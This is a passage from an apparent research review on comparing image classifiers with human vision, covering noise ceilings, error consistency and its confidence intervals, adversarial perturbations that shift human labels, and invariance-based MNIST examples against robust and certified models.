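For the lower bound, they predicted each person's answer from the majority of the other nine. For the upper bound, they used the majority of all ten, including the person whose answer they were predicting. A tied majority scored half a point. The table shows the results for single images with two possible labels:

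| Votes among ten people | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

When ten people divide evenly on an image, removing any one of them leaves the other nine favoring the label that person didn't choose, five to four. The prediction is therefore wrong for all ten, which gives the zero in the last row. This is the only split of ten people between two labels on which the bounds differ. Smaller panels give wider gaps. With three people, a two-to-one vote gives bounds of 0.33 and 0.67.

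Nine people achieve the lower bound, so it is a fair target for a model. It somewhat understates what is possible, because nine people give only a rough estimate of what most people would say. The upper bound overstates what is possible, because each prediction draws partly on the answer it is meant to predict, but no model that gives one answer per image could score above it on the same data. A model that scores well below the lower bound fails to capture something that people's answers have in common.

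For error consistency, the usual ceiling is the average κ between pairs of people. This may be an unfair comparison if a model's κ is measured against a whole panel, since an average may be easier to match than one erratic individual. Athreya and Malladi checked this with the ten observers who had labelled the silhouettes. The average κ was 0.489 over all 45 pairs of observers and 0.487 when each observer was compared with the other nine together, so the choice made almost no difference on these data. Individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so some people shared hardly more errors than chance would produce.

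### Scores that use confidence

Raw agreement gives a guess the same weight as a confident answer. Signed-rank cosine similarity, which Golan, Siegelman and others used in 2023, gives confident answers more weight. Reznik's team had participants choose between two labels and mark each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. The team coded the answers on a scale from +3 (certain of one label) to −3 (certain of the other), with guesses coded as +1 or −1. For the model, they took the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities it gave the two labels. The sign of this number shows which label the model rated more probable, and the size shows by how much.

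The next step is to rank each observer's answers by size, with 1 for the least confident, and put the signs back. If rᵢ(person) and rᵢ(model) are the signed ranks for image i, the score over n images is

SRCS = [ sum over i of rᵢ(person) × rᵢ(model) ] / (1² + 2² + … + n²)

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no systematic relationship. Here is an example with three images, in which positive numbers stand for "lion" and negative numbers for "frog":

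| Image | Person | Signed rank | Model A | Signed rank | Model B | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lion, certain (+3) | +3 | +4.0 | +2 | −4.0 | −3 |
| 2 | Lion, guessing (+1) | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | Frog, hesitating (−2) | −2 | −6.0 | −3 | −1.0 | −2 |

Both models choose the same label as the person on two of the three images, so their raw agreement is equal. Model A scores (6 − 1 + 6) / 14 = 0.79, because it disagrees with the person only where the person was guessing. Model B scores (−9 + 1 + 4) / 14 = −0.29, because it confidently rejects the answer the person was most sure of.

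Only the order of the confidence values matters, so a model isn't penalized for being overconfident about everything. Tied values share their average rank, and with three levels of confidence there are many ties. If a person was certain about all three images, each would get a rank of 2, and a model that chose the same label as the person for all of them would score only 12/14, or 0.86. A raw score can therefore understate agreement, and the noise ceiling has to be calculated with the same formula.

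### Error bars for error consistency

Papers have often reported κ as a single number, without indicating how much it would change if the experiment were repeated. Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals using a bootstrap, which imitates repeat experiments by resampling the data. For each of N images, the experimenter records whether the person and the model were each right. A computer then draws N of these pairs of results at random, returning each pair before the next draw, and recalculates κ. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the κ values form the confidence interval.

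The intervals are wide. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials. That is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in model-vs-human, a benchmark that Geirhos and others published in 2021. In small experiments with very accurate observers, some resamples also contain no errors by one observer, which makes κ zero and pulls the estimate down.

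Klein's group recommends at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. They also provide a significance test that simulates pairs of observers with independent errors and accuracies that fit the data, then counts how often these pairs produce a κ at least as far from zero as the measured one.

They also offer a more intuitive way to read κ. Imagine that a model copies the person's result on a fraction c of the images and otherwise answers independently. If the two have the same accuracy, κ equals c, so a κ of 0.3 is what one would see if the model copied 30% of the person's results. If the accuracies differ, κ equals c multiplied by a mismatch factor,

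f = (1 − p₁² − (1 − p₁)²) / (1 − expected)

where p₁ is the accuracy of the observer whose results are copied. In the running example, f is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69, so a κ of 0.31 corresponds to copying about 44% of the person's results. If the person copies from the model instead, f is 1.23 and the same κ corresponds to copying only 25%. Nobody is really copying, of course, and the two answers show how much the reading depends on which observer comes first.

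The factor disappears when the copied observer is right exactly half the time, and κ then equals the copied fraction whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore strongly recommend images that people label correctly half the time. But they also advise aiming for 75% accuracy, which keeps participants motivated and avoids extreme accuracies, so an experimenter has to choose between a κ that is easy to interpret and a task that is less discouraging.

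When Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to model-vs-human, the main result still held, with people more consistent with each other than any of the 52 models was with people. The ranking of the models was less secure, because each model's interval overlapped its neighbour's. Over 10,000 resamples, the average rank correlation with the published order (Kendall's τ) was 0.88. Klein and colleagues read this as an 88% chance that two models keep their order. But τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so the figure should be about 94%. The benchmark can distinguish models that are far apart in the ranking, but often not those close together.

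The same was true of Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and behaviour of primates. The leaderboard does not store the models' individual answers, so Klein's group used the copying model to simulate them. A network trained to match images with captions came first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious way to compare them. As Athreya and Malladi note, all models label the same images, so an unusually hard set of images affects them together. An interval for the difference between two models would therefore be narrower than the overlap suggests. This more sensitive test might settle some of the rankings that look unresolved.

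### Resampling people as well as images

Resampling images shows how much a score might change if the same people saw other images. It does not show how much the score might change with other people, though most papers are meant to support conclusions about people in general. Pairs of observers differ so much that a new panel of ten could easily produce a different noise ceiling.

It is also wrong to resample individual answers as if they were independent, because that would make the interval too narrow. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, 60 people each judged 168 of 1,008 images, which gave 10,080 answers. One participant who misunderstood the task would affect 168 of those answers, and one peculiar image would affect ten.

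In each of 10,000 resampling rounds, a computer drew both participants and images at random with replacement, then recalculated every score and both bounds of the noise ceiling from those people's answers to those images. It used the same draws for every model, so the differences between models were paired. The resulting interval allows for both the choice of people and the choice of images.

### Models that are more accurate than people

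In the 2020 comparison, people were more accurate than the networks on all three kinds of altered picture. Later studies have had to score models that make fewer mistakes than people do.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tests models on distortions that were unlikely to appear in their training data, even in vast collections of pictures from the web. The distortions rebuild photographs as mosaics of other pictures, break them into vertical lines, add digital glitches, cover them with geometric shapes or small stickers, or change their brightness in a checkerboard pattern, each at five strengths. Nineteen people each labelled 600 distorted images in a darkened laboratory. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two seconds to choose one of 16 categories.

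People averaged 47.0% correct, and the best participant reached 55.2%. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the best reached 67.5%. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the figure caption, but from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text. Li and colleagues concluded that models had become more accurate without becoming more human. They suspect that models use the background when the object is hidden, since the stickers cover about 92% of the object at the highest strength.

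The explanation is plausible, but κ gives it less support than it seems to. On images covered with geometric shapes, the most accurate model scored 81% and the average person 34%. Even if that model had correctly labelled every image that people did, κ could not have exceeded about 0.22. Over all six distortions, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.60. κ between people can't be calculated for comparison, because each image had only one human answer. Klein and colleagues list an earlier version of the study among those that reported κ without confidence intervals, and Thomas Klein is an author of both papers.

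Athreya and Malladi's August 2026 study has a better reference point. They tested 45 models on four tasks about Gestalt grouping, the way people see separate elements as wholes. The models were 15 image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers, and 30 systems that answer questions about pictures in words. Three tasks asked for the odd one out of three colours, the odd one out of three objects, and the number of dot colours in a chart. The fourth used 80 of the black silhouettes from the 2020 comparison and the answers of the same ten observers. Only this task had both correct labels and a record of each person's answers, which are needed to calculate error consistency.

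They compared each model with the whole panel at once. If m is 1 when the model is right about an image and 0 when it is wrong, and p is the share of the ten people who were right, then

κ = 2 × covariance(m, p) / (1 − expected)

In this form, κ measures whether the images that are hard for people are also hard for the model. Its value was never more than 0.013 from the average of ten separate comparisons.

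People labeled 72% of the silhouettes correctly, and 34 of the 45 models were more accurate. Of those 34, only Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493) reached the human average κ of 0.489. The median κ of the other 30 was 78% of the human average. More accurate models did not reliably make more human-like errors. SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, was right 84% of the time with a κ of 0.365, while CLIP, a similar encoder, was right 75% of the time with a κ of 0.453.

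The models' accuracies on this task were fairly close to people's, so the accuracy mismatch that limits κ in *LAION-C* is less of a problem here. The comparison uses only 80 images, far fewer than the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend, although each image has ten human answers. Athreya and Malladi therefore describe the leading models as level with people, not ahead of them. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human average, and the most typical of the ten observers had a κ of 0.616 with the other nine. The bootstrap resampled the images but not the people, so the intervals omit uncertainty about whether another ten people would have found the same silhouettes hard.

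## Small changes that shift what people report seeing

Three experiments published between 2018 and 2023 showed people altered photographs to test the assumption that small changes don't affect people's labels. In the first two, the alterations shifted people's choices slightly towards the category the attack targeted. In the third, most people stopped reporting the original animal when a robust model had guided the alterations, but alterations of the same size from a standard model had almost no effect.

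### A brief look at a cat or a dog

Elsayed and colleagues paired cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage. They altered each photograph, changing each colour value by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, until ten networks all assigned it to the other category in its pair. An attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool a system that the attacker cannot inspect, such as a brain. Each network also had a layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, much as the eye does.

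The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals, but the alterations may simply have made the pictures harder to see.

To check this, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, so that the noise was just as strong but no longer lined up with the object. Two networks not used to design the attack gave the label the attacker intended for 57% to 89% of the pictures with an upright perturbation, and for at most 1.5% of those with a flipped one. People also made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) republished these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine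 perception* and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

An upright perturbation might still hide a cat's ears better than a flipped one, without making the cat look more like a dog. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both available answers were wrong. A participant choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", this time by up to 40 steps. Poor image quality would make the aeroplane harder to recognise, but it would not give participants a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". A general preference for one button would not matter either, because the researchers altered half the pictures towards each answer.

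People chose the target category more than half the time for all three pairs, so the perturbations must have carried some information about the target. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for the vegetables. It was statistically significant when people answered quickly, but not when they answered slowly. These trials do not show that anyone mistook an aeroplane for a dog, since "aeroplane" was not an option.

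Elsayed and colleagues had only weak evidence that unhurried people keep the original label. It consisted of the example pictures in the paper and an email survey of 13 participants about a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time to sort cats from dogs. They mislabeled 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the control pictures, so people still chose the original label in most cases, even with perturbations four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The researchers acknowledge that perturbations covering important parts of the object may explain some of the difference, both in this test and in the hurried one.

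### Two versions of the same photograph

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made the changes smaller, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. They used six accurate ImageNet networks to design the changes. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Because both versions showed the same object, recognising it did not help participants choose, so even a weak influence from the changes could show in their choices.

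Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for how often they chose the version that the networks favoured, averaged over the four budgets. Guessing would give 50%.

| The two versions | Choices that matched the networks | What else might explain the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to be more catlike to the networks, and the same cat altered to be less so | 53–55% | One version may simply be sharper |
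| A picture of something else altered towards "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 55–57% | One version may look more distorted |
| A picture altered towards "cat", and the same picture altered towards "truck" | 55–57% | People may interpret an odd question in different ways |

The comparison between "cat" and "truck" is the most convincing. Participants judged such pairs both on which picture looked more like a cat and on which looked more like a truck, and their choices changed with the question. Someone who always picked the cleaner picture would have given the same answer to both questions and matched the networks only half the time. The weakness is that the question makes little sense, since neither of two nearly identical omelettes looks much like a cat.

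The effect is real but small. If the perturbation determined the answer on some trials and people guessed at random on the rest, a rate of 56% would mean that it determined about one answer in eight. At the smallest budget, two steps, people in the third experiment chose the predicted version 52% of the time, which corresponds to one answer in 25. A network not used to design the attack chose it 85.3% of the time, which corresponds to about seven answers in ten. The pictures that most affected this kind of network were only slightly more likely to affect people, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

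Choosing between two pictures is also different from labeling one. In a separate test, Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered pictures, and the participants made relatively few errors even at 16 steps, four times the ImageNet leaderboard's limit. This supports the assumption that small changes do not alter human labels, at least for attacks on networks like these.

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the pull to patterns across many pixels that both people and networks pick up from natural images, and doubt that it depends on a network being built like the brain. Perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches, swayed people, and so did those from self-attention networks, which compare all parts of an image with each other and resemble the visual system less. When participants chose directly between the two, they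 more often picked the self-attention version as closer to the target. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges and appeared to follow the outlines already in the picture. People also tended to prefer whichever perturbation had the stronger edges, which suggests that the more persuasive changes partly redrew the object.

### Changes guided by a robust model

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They used four versions of the network ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used each version to create attacks that pushed a photograph either away from its original category, with no particular target, or towards a chosen category.

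The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards. People then chose the best description from nine options: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The original category was on the list, unlike in the aeroplane trials.

At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from the model trained at a budget of 3 stopped people from naming the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The standard model's perturbations had almost no effect on people in either case. Blending each photograph with a real photograph of the target category, up to the same budget, also did not make people more likely to choose the target.

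A budget of 30 is easier to judge as a change per value. Each picture has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly, each value moves by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077, which is about 20 steps out of 255. The table compares this with other changes to a picture of the same size.

| Change | ℓ2 length | Steps per value, if spread evenly |
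|---|---|---|
| Largest change within the ImageNet leaderboard's budget (4/255) | 6.1 | 4 |
| Budget at which people's choice of the target first passed 10% | 9 | 6 |
| Largest change within a budget of 8/255 | 12.2 | 8 |
| Main budget of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | 30 | 20 |
| Largest change within the main budget of Elsayed and colleagues (32/255) | 48.7 | 32 |
| Typical difference between two ImageNet photographs | 130 | 85 |

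The ℓ2 norm allows the change to be uneven. An attack that left three quarters of the picture unchanged could change the remaining quarter by about 39 steps per value, enough to redraw part of an animal.

Gaziv and colleagues chose this range because people's labels withstand random noise up to a length of about 30, and researchers had generally inferred that people would withstand any change of that size. The experiment contradicts that inference, but it is less relevant to the leaderboards, because a length of 30 is about five times the maximum that the ImageNet budget allows. People chose the target more than 10% of the time only once the length reached 9, which is also outside that budget. Even 10% is a rise, because people shown a dog rarely answer "crab". These figures are averages, so some pictures may change category at smaller lengths. Fort attacked small CIFAR-100 pictures within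 8/255 and reports that successful attacks "not infrequently" affected human perception in a similar way.

People were still more stable than the model. An attack program can use the inner workings of the network it attacks, but not those of a brain, so Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network of the same design, trained from different random starting values. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted this second network.

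The effect on people also depended on how the model was trained for robustness. Perturbations from the model trained at a budget of 1 affected people less. Those from the model trained at a budget of 10 could steer people towards a target but disrupted their reports less for a given size of change. Perturbations from models trained with the ℓ∞ norm, which the best-known leaderboard budgets use, were significantly weaker at steering people than those from models trained with the ℓ2 norm.

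The failure of the standard model is consistent with the small effect that Veerabadran and colleagues measured. They found a shift of a few percentage points when people chose between two versions of an omelette image, and a shift that small would be hard to detect when people are naming an animal they can plainly see. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* includes a toy problem which suggests that the robust model did so much better because an attack on it has to alter the strong cues that people also use.

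Brain data are consistent with this explanation. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examined networks fitted to brain scans of people looking at natural scenes, focusing on regions that respond to faces, bodies or places. Small targeted changes moved the predicted responses in brain-like directions when the underlying network was robust, but not when it was standard. These are only predicted responses, so the effect of such changes on the brain regions themselves is unknown. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prince and others that compared control over neural activity and found it stronger with adversarially trained networks.

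### A shared mistake or a new object

Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "bugs" in human vision. On this reading, an altered picture of a dog that people report as a bird still shows a dog, and people share the model's weakness. But the attack may instead have added enough bird features to make "bird" the correct answer, in which case neither people nor the model is wrong.

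Part of this dispute is about whether the source photograph's label or the human reference label counts as correct. There is also a factual question of whether a careful viewer could point to features of a bird in the altered picture, or would see a dog again after looking more closely.

Varying the viewing time can help show whether these reports are mistakes. The errors that Elsayed and colleagues produced mostly disappear when people can look for as long as they like, so "mistake" is a fair description of them. Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds and found that it made little difference. This is some evidence against a mistake that a longer look would correct, but 800 milliseconds is still short. A better test would be to leave the picture on the screen indefinitely, ask people to name it in their own words, and have them mark the parts that led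 to their answer. If most people still wrote "bird" and marked the same beak, it would be hard to argue that they were misreading a picture of a dog.

Gaziv and colleagues also started some attacks from random noise instead of a photograph. People chose the target category for 70% of these pictures, compared with 60% when the attack started from a photograph of one of the nine animals. Noise has no true category, so anything in the picture that guided people to the target must have come from the attack. This favours the view that the perturbations add content, though the content may be crude, since the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories.

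A third possibility, which Dujmović and colleagues raised about fooling images, is that people may make an educated guess from colour or texture because they have to pick from a short list. That could account for some of the answers to the noise pictures. It is less convincing for the photographs, because people could have chosen the original category and about 90% of the time they did not. Still, someone who could no longer make out the dog might have chosen "bird" over "crab" because of a feathery texture, without seeing a bird.

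The best evidence that a robust model's perturbations contain real features comes from using them to teach people. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, reversed the attack by pushing photographs further towards the category they already belonged to. They showed 62 people photographs of animals for 17 milliseconds each and asked them to choose from 16 categories. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% at an ℓ2 budget of 20. Three conventional enhancement methods, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, changed the photographs more but had no significant effect on accuracy.

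That result alone could mean that the model exploits a weakness in human vision in a way that helps people. Talbot and colleagues also taught beginners to tell apart four kinds of moth. One group trained on ordinary photographs and the other on enhanced ones. The enhancement started at an ℓ2 budget of 8 and faded as training went on. Both groups then took a test on unaltered photographs, where guessing would give 25%. The group trained on ordinary photographs scored 47%, and the group trained on enhanced ones scored 58%. With four kinds of skin lesion, the scores were 38% and 45%.

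The labels on the test photographs did not depend on what the learners saw, which partly meets Elsayed and colleagues' call for a "better ground truth signal". If the perturbations had only triggered a quirk of human vision, studying them should not have helped anyone recognise an unaltered moth. In one kind of moth, the model had enlarged the distinctive wing spots, which are a real feature of the species.

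Part of the benefit came from the order of the training pictures. When Talbot and colleagues shuffled them, so that the most enhanced ones no longer came first, the moth score fell to 53% and the advantage for skin lesions almost vanished. The teaching results show that a robust model has learned some features that are useful for recognising real objects. For teaching, the model enlarges features the object already has, such as a moth's spots, whereas in an attack it adds features to a picture of something else, such as a beak to a dog. Even the helpful changes could make a picture less faithful to the scene. In one photograph, the model blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind an antelope to strengthen the label "antelope".

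Recordings from monkeys also support the idea of a shared weakness. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. On the first day they measured how small groups of neurons responded to natural photographs. Overnight they fitted a network to these responses and used it to alter new photographs so that a chosen group would fire more. On the second day they showed the monkeys the original and altered versions.

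Some of the changes had very large effects on neural activity. One group of neurons fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to 50 unaltered photographs, and 514 times a second on average in response to the altered versions. Painted content probably does not explain this, because the altered pictures looked almost the same to the researchers as the unaltered ones. But the researchers did not ask for labels, so the recordings do not show whether the monkeys saw anything different.

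For the large changes in the 2023 experiment, the evidence leans towards real content, although nobody has shown that the new labels would survive unlimited viewing. Even if they did, people and robust models might place the boundary between categories differently. Reznik and colleagues point out that a perturbation can transfer from a model to people when the two correspond only in part. Two observers can agree that feathers make a dog more like a bird and still disagree about how many feathers it takes to make it one. People needed about twice as much perturbation as the comparison network to leave the original category, so at least that boundary was further away for them.

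## Handwritten digits changed for people but not for the model

People kept the original label for photographs under larger changes than the comparison network did, but the reverse can happen with handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to MNIST digits that led people to read a different digit, and found that models built to withstand small changes mostly did not change their labels to match. The study first appeared as a 2019 workshop paper by Jacobsen and colleagues. The 2020 paper added larger changes, digits redrawn by hand and a test of a model with a mathematical guarantee.

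They used MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained models to withstand large changes, and many researchers considered it close to solved. Their ℓ∞ budgets were 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 and 102 steps out of 255, compared with the usual 8 steps for CIFAR-10.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

People's labels are expensive to collect, so Tramèr and colleagues made one set of altered digits and used it for every model. Their algorithm searches for the smallest change that will lead people to read a different digit, without using the classifier under test.

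When the starting image is an 8, the program takes all the training digits that are not 8s, except the least typical 20%. It makes many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it by up to 50%. People should read the same digit after any of these changes. If the ℓ0 norm measures the change, the program then picks the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the researchers' worked example, this is a 3.

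Swapping the 8 for that 3 would change more pixels than necessary, so the program marks the pixels that differ in value by more than half the full range. It then sorts them into patches with spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing points into groups. Of the three patches in this example, one is enough to turn the 8 into a 3, while another only adds pixels to the bottom of the 3.

Three patches give eight possible combinations, and the program tries them all. It scores how plausible each candidate is as an example of its class, using a generative network that can produce digits of a chosen class, so a person doesn't have to inspect each result. These refinements halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from their originals in an average of 25.9 pixels, or about 3% of the image.

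The ℓ∞ version is simpler because every pixel can change by the full budget, so there are no patches to choose. The researchers decided in advance which digits each digit could become (a 1 always became a 7 or a 4), and the program moved each pixel towards its value in the target digit as far as the budget allowed. At a budget of 0.4, a white stroke that should disappear can fade only to 0.6, and a new stroke on a black background can brighten only to 0.4. The old digit is still brighter than the new one where they differ, so it is unsurprising that this attack often failed.

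One of the researchers also made a set by hand, redrawing 50 random test digits in an image editor that enforced the limit. They changed each one in whatever way they thought made it a different digit.

### What forty people read

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered and the rest drawn at random from the altered sets. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The table shows how often the alterations changed the human reference label.

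| Altered digits | Made by | New human label |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Algorithm | 55% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

In the two hand-made rows, a person with an image editor did barely better than the algorithm at a budget of 0.3, which suggests that few digits can be convincingly changed into another within that distance. At 0.4, hand editing worked on nearly nine digits in ten. The assumption that people give an altered digit its original label therefore holds for most digits at 0.3 but fails for most at 0.4.

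Some of these rates are probably a little too high. For the ℓ0 images, Tramèr and colleagues reported 55 that met their 70% rule for a new label, 34 for which 70% of people kept the original label, and 18 with no consensus. These add up to 107, but there were only 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues reported that 48 met the rule for a new label, which brings the total to 100, and gave 55% as the overall success rate. For the ℓ∞ images at 0.3, they also reported that 14 met the 70% rule but gave a success rate of 21%.

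The likely explanation is that 55 and 21 are plurality counts. Under the 70% rule, the success rates would be 48% and 14%. The workshop paper did not include the larger budget or the hand-made digits, so it can't be used to check the other rates.

Each altered digit also had few judges. Forty people labelled 50 altered digits each, giving 2,000 labels. The algorithm made 300 images and the researcher made at least 50 more, so each image had fewer than six judges on average. With five judges, one person's label can decide whether an image meets the 70% rule.

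### How the models labelled the same digits

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models on the images whose human label had changed, this time explicitly using the plurality label. One was an undefended ResNet-18. Two were adversarially trained networks of the kind Mądry and colleagues introduced, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and the other with an ℓ2 budget of 2. The ℓ0-Sparse model applies a filter meant to remove changes to a few pixels. ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", has a generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel either black or white.

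The first three numeric columns show how often each model gave an altered digit the same new label that people gave it. The last three show ordinary robustness, the share of images on which the model kept the test label under a conventional attack. All six models matched people on 99% of the unaltered digits.

| Model | Matches people, ℓ0 | Matches people, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Matches people, ℓ∞ 0.4 | Robust, ℓ0 (25 pixels) | Robust, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Robust, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
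|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* | 45% | 8% | 0% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% | 43% | 8% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% | 63% | 77% | 60% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 56%* | 0% | 16%* | 0% | 92% | 7% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* | 40% | 1% | 0% |

An asterisk marks images whose changes fall outside the range the model was designed to withstand. Tramèr and colleagues do not count results on these images as attacks on the model.

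The undefended network agreed with people most often on all three sets of images, although it had no robustness to conventional attacks. On the ℓ∞ images at 0.3, the two models most robust to such attacks never gave people's new label. However, less robust models did not always agree with people more often. The ℓ2-trained network was less robust to ℓ0 attacks than Binary-ABS, yet it agreed with people on fewer of the ℓ0 images. The ℓ∞-trained network had no robustness to ℓ0 attacks, yet it agreed with people much less often than the undefended network did.

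Binary-ABS turns every pixel black or white, which can produce both a good robustness score and poor agreement with people. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.4, the model turns it black again, and a white pixel lowered to 0.6 goes back to white. The classifier therefore receives something very close to the original digit whatever the attacker does within the budget. This defeats a conventional attack, but when an attack changes the digit for people, it also erases the strokes they use to read the new digit. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy classifier that turned every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5. They made pairs of digits that people read differently but that became identical after this step.

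The percentages for the ℓ∞ images at 0.3 come from only 21 images. The undefended network's 33% is seven images, ABS's 14% is three, and the ℓ2-trained network's 5% is one. The difference between seven images and none is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences between the robust models could easily be chance.

The choice of undefended network matters too. The 2019 paper's network matched human labels on 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images. It did slightly worse than ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network on the first set and no better than most of the robust models on the second. A clear contrast between undefended and robust models appeared only in 2020, when the researchers used a different undefended network. The six models differ in design as well as robustness, so the table alone cannot show that robustness training caused the disagreement.

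In a better-controlled comparison, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with the same design, changing only the budget used in adversarial training, from 0 to 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm. As the budget rose, the networks agreed with people on fewer of the label-changing digits. Even budgets below 0.1 lowered agreement. A second series, trained against the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) as a stand-in for ℓ0, also agreed with people less on the ℓ0 images as the budget rose.

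The series also showed that training a network to resist changes of one size reduced its agreement with people on larger changes, against which the training gave almost no protection. A network trained at 0.2 kept the test label on only 6% of digits under a conventional attack at 0.3, yet it still matched people less often than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

### The certified model

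Robustness scores usually come from attacks, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail too. Some models instead come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change up to a set size can alter the model's answer. Zhang and others published such a model in 2019. For 87% of the MNIST test images, they proved that it returns the test label for every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4.

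Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on all 100 digits that their algorithm had altered by 0.4, including those that people still read as the original. The model returned the test label for 96 of them, which is excellent by the usual way of scoring. But it matched people's labels on only 63%, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. People had kept the original label on 63 of the 100 images, so always returning the original label would have matched people's labels about as often.

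On the 50 hand-made digits, the model matched people 12% of the time. This is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, and Tramèr and colleagues call it no better than chance. But the model was probably not guessing. People kept the original label on 12% of these digits, so a model that always returned the original label would also score 12%.

None of this contradicts the proof. For a certified image x with test label y, the proof establishes that

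f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4.

The formula contains the model, the stored label and a distance, but not the labelling oracle. It guarantees that the model's answer stays the same within that distance. The answer stays correct only if people would label every image within that distance as y, and the hand-made digits show that for many test images they would not.

The certificate also makes the model's mistakes easier to find. If someone redraws a certified 3 within the budget so that people read it as a 5, the proof guarantees that the model will still label it a 3, so the disagreement is known without running the model.

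This result does not depend much on how typical the altered digits are, because a certificate covers every image in its range and a single clear counterexample shows that the range is too wide. It therefore matters less that one researcher drew all the hand-made digits, especially as other people then judged them. The 88% success rate, however, reflects one person's skill with an image editor on small, coarse pictures in which a few pixels can make a stroke, so it is weak evidence of how often such changes would work on other kinds of image.

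### Training on the relabelled digits

If the problem comes from training a model to keep the old label on digits that people would relabel, one remedy is to train it on those digits with people's labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They made 500 altered digits with Tramèr's algorithm, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer for each. For comparison, they also trained on 500 digits with the algorithm's own labels, which they describe as the label of the image the algorithm started from.

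They started with two copies of the same small network, one standard and one adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and trained each further on the altered digits. They measured each network's agreement with people on 100 hand-made digits from Tramèr and colleagues, which they had kept out of training.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered digits | Robust, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Matches people, hand-made digits |
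|---|---|---|---|
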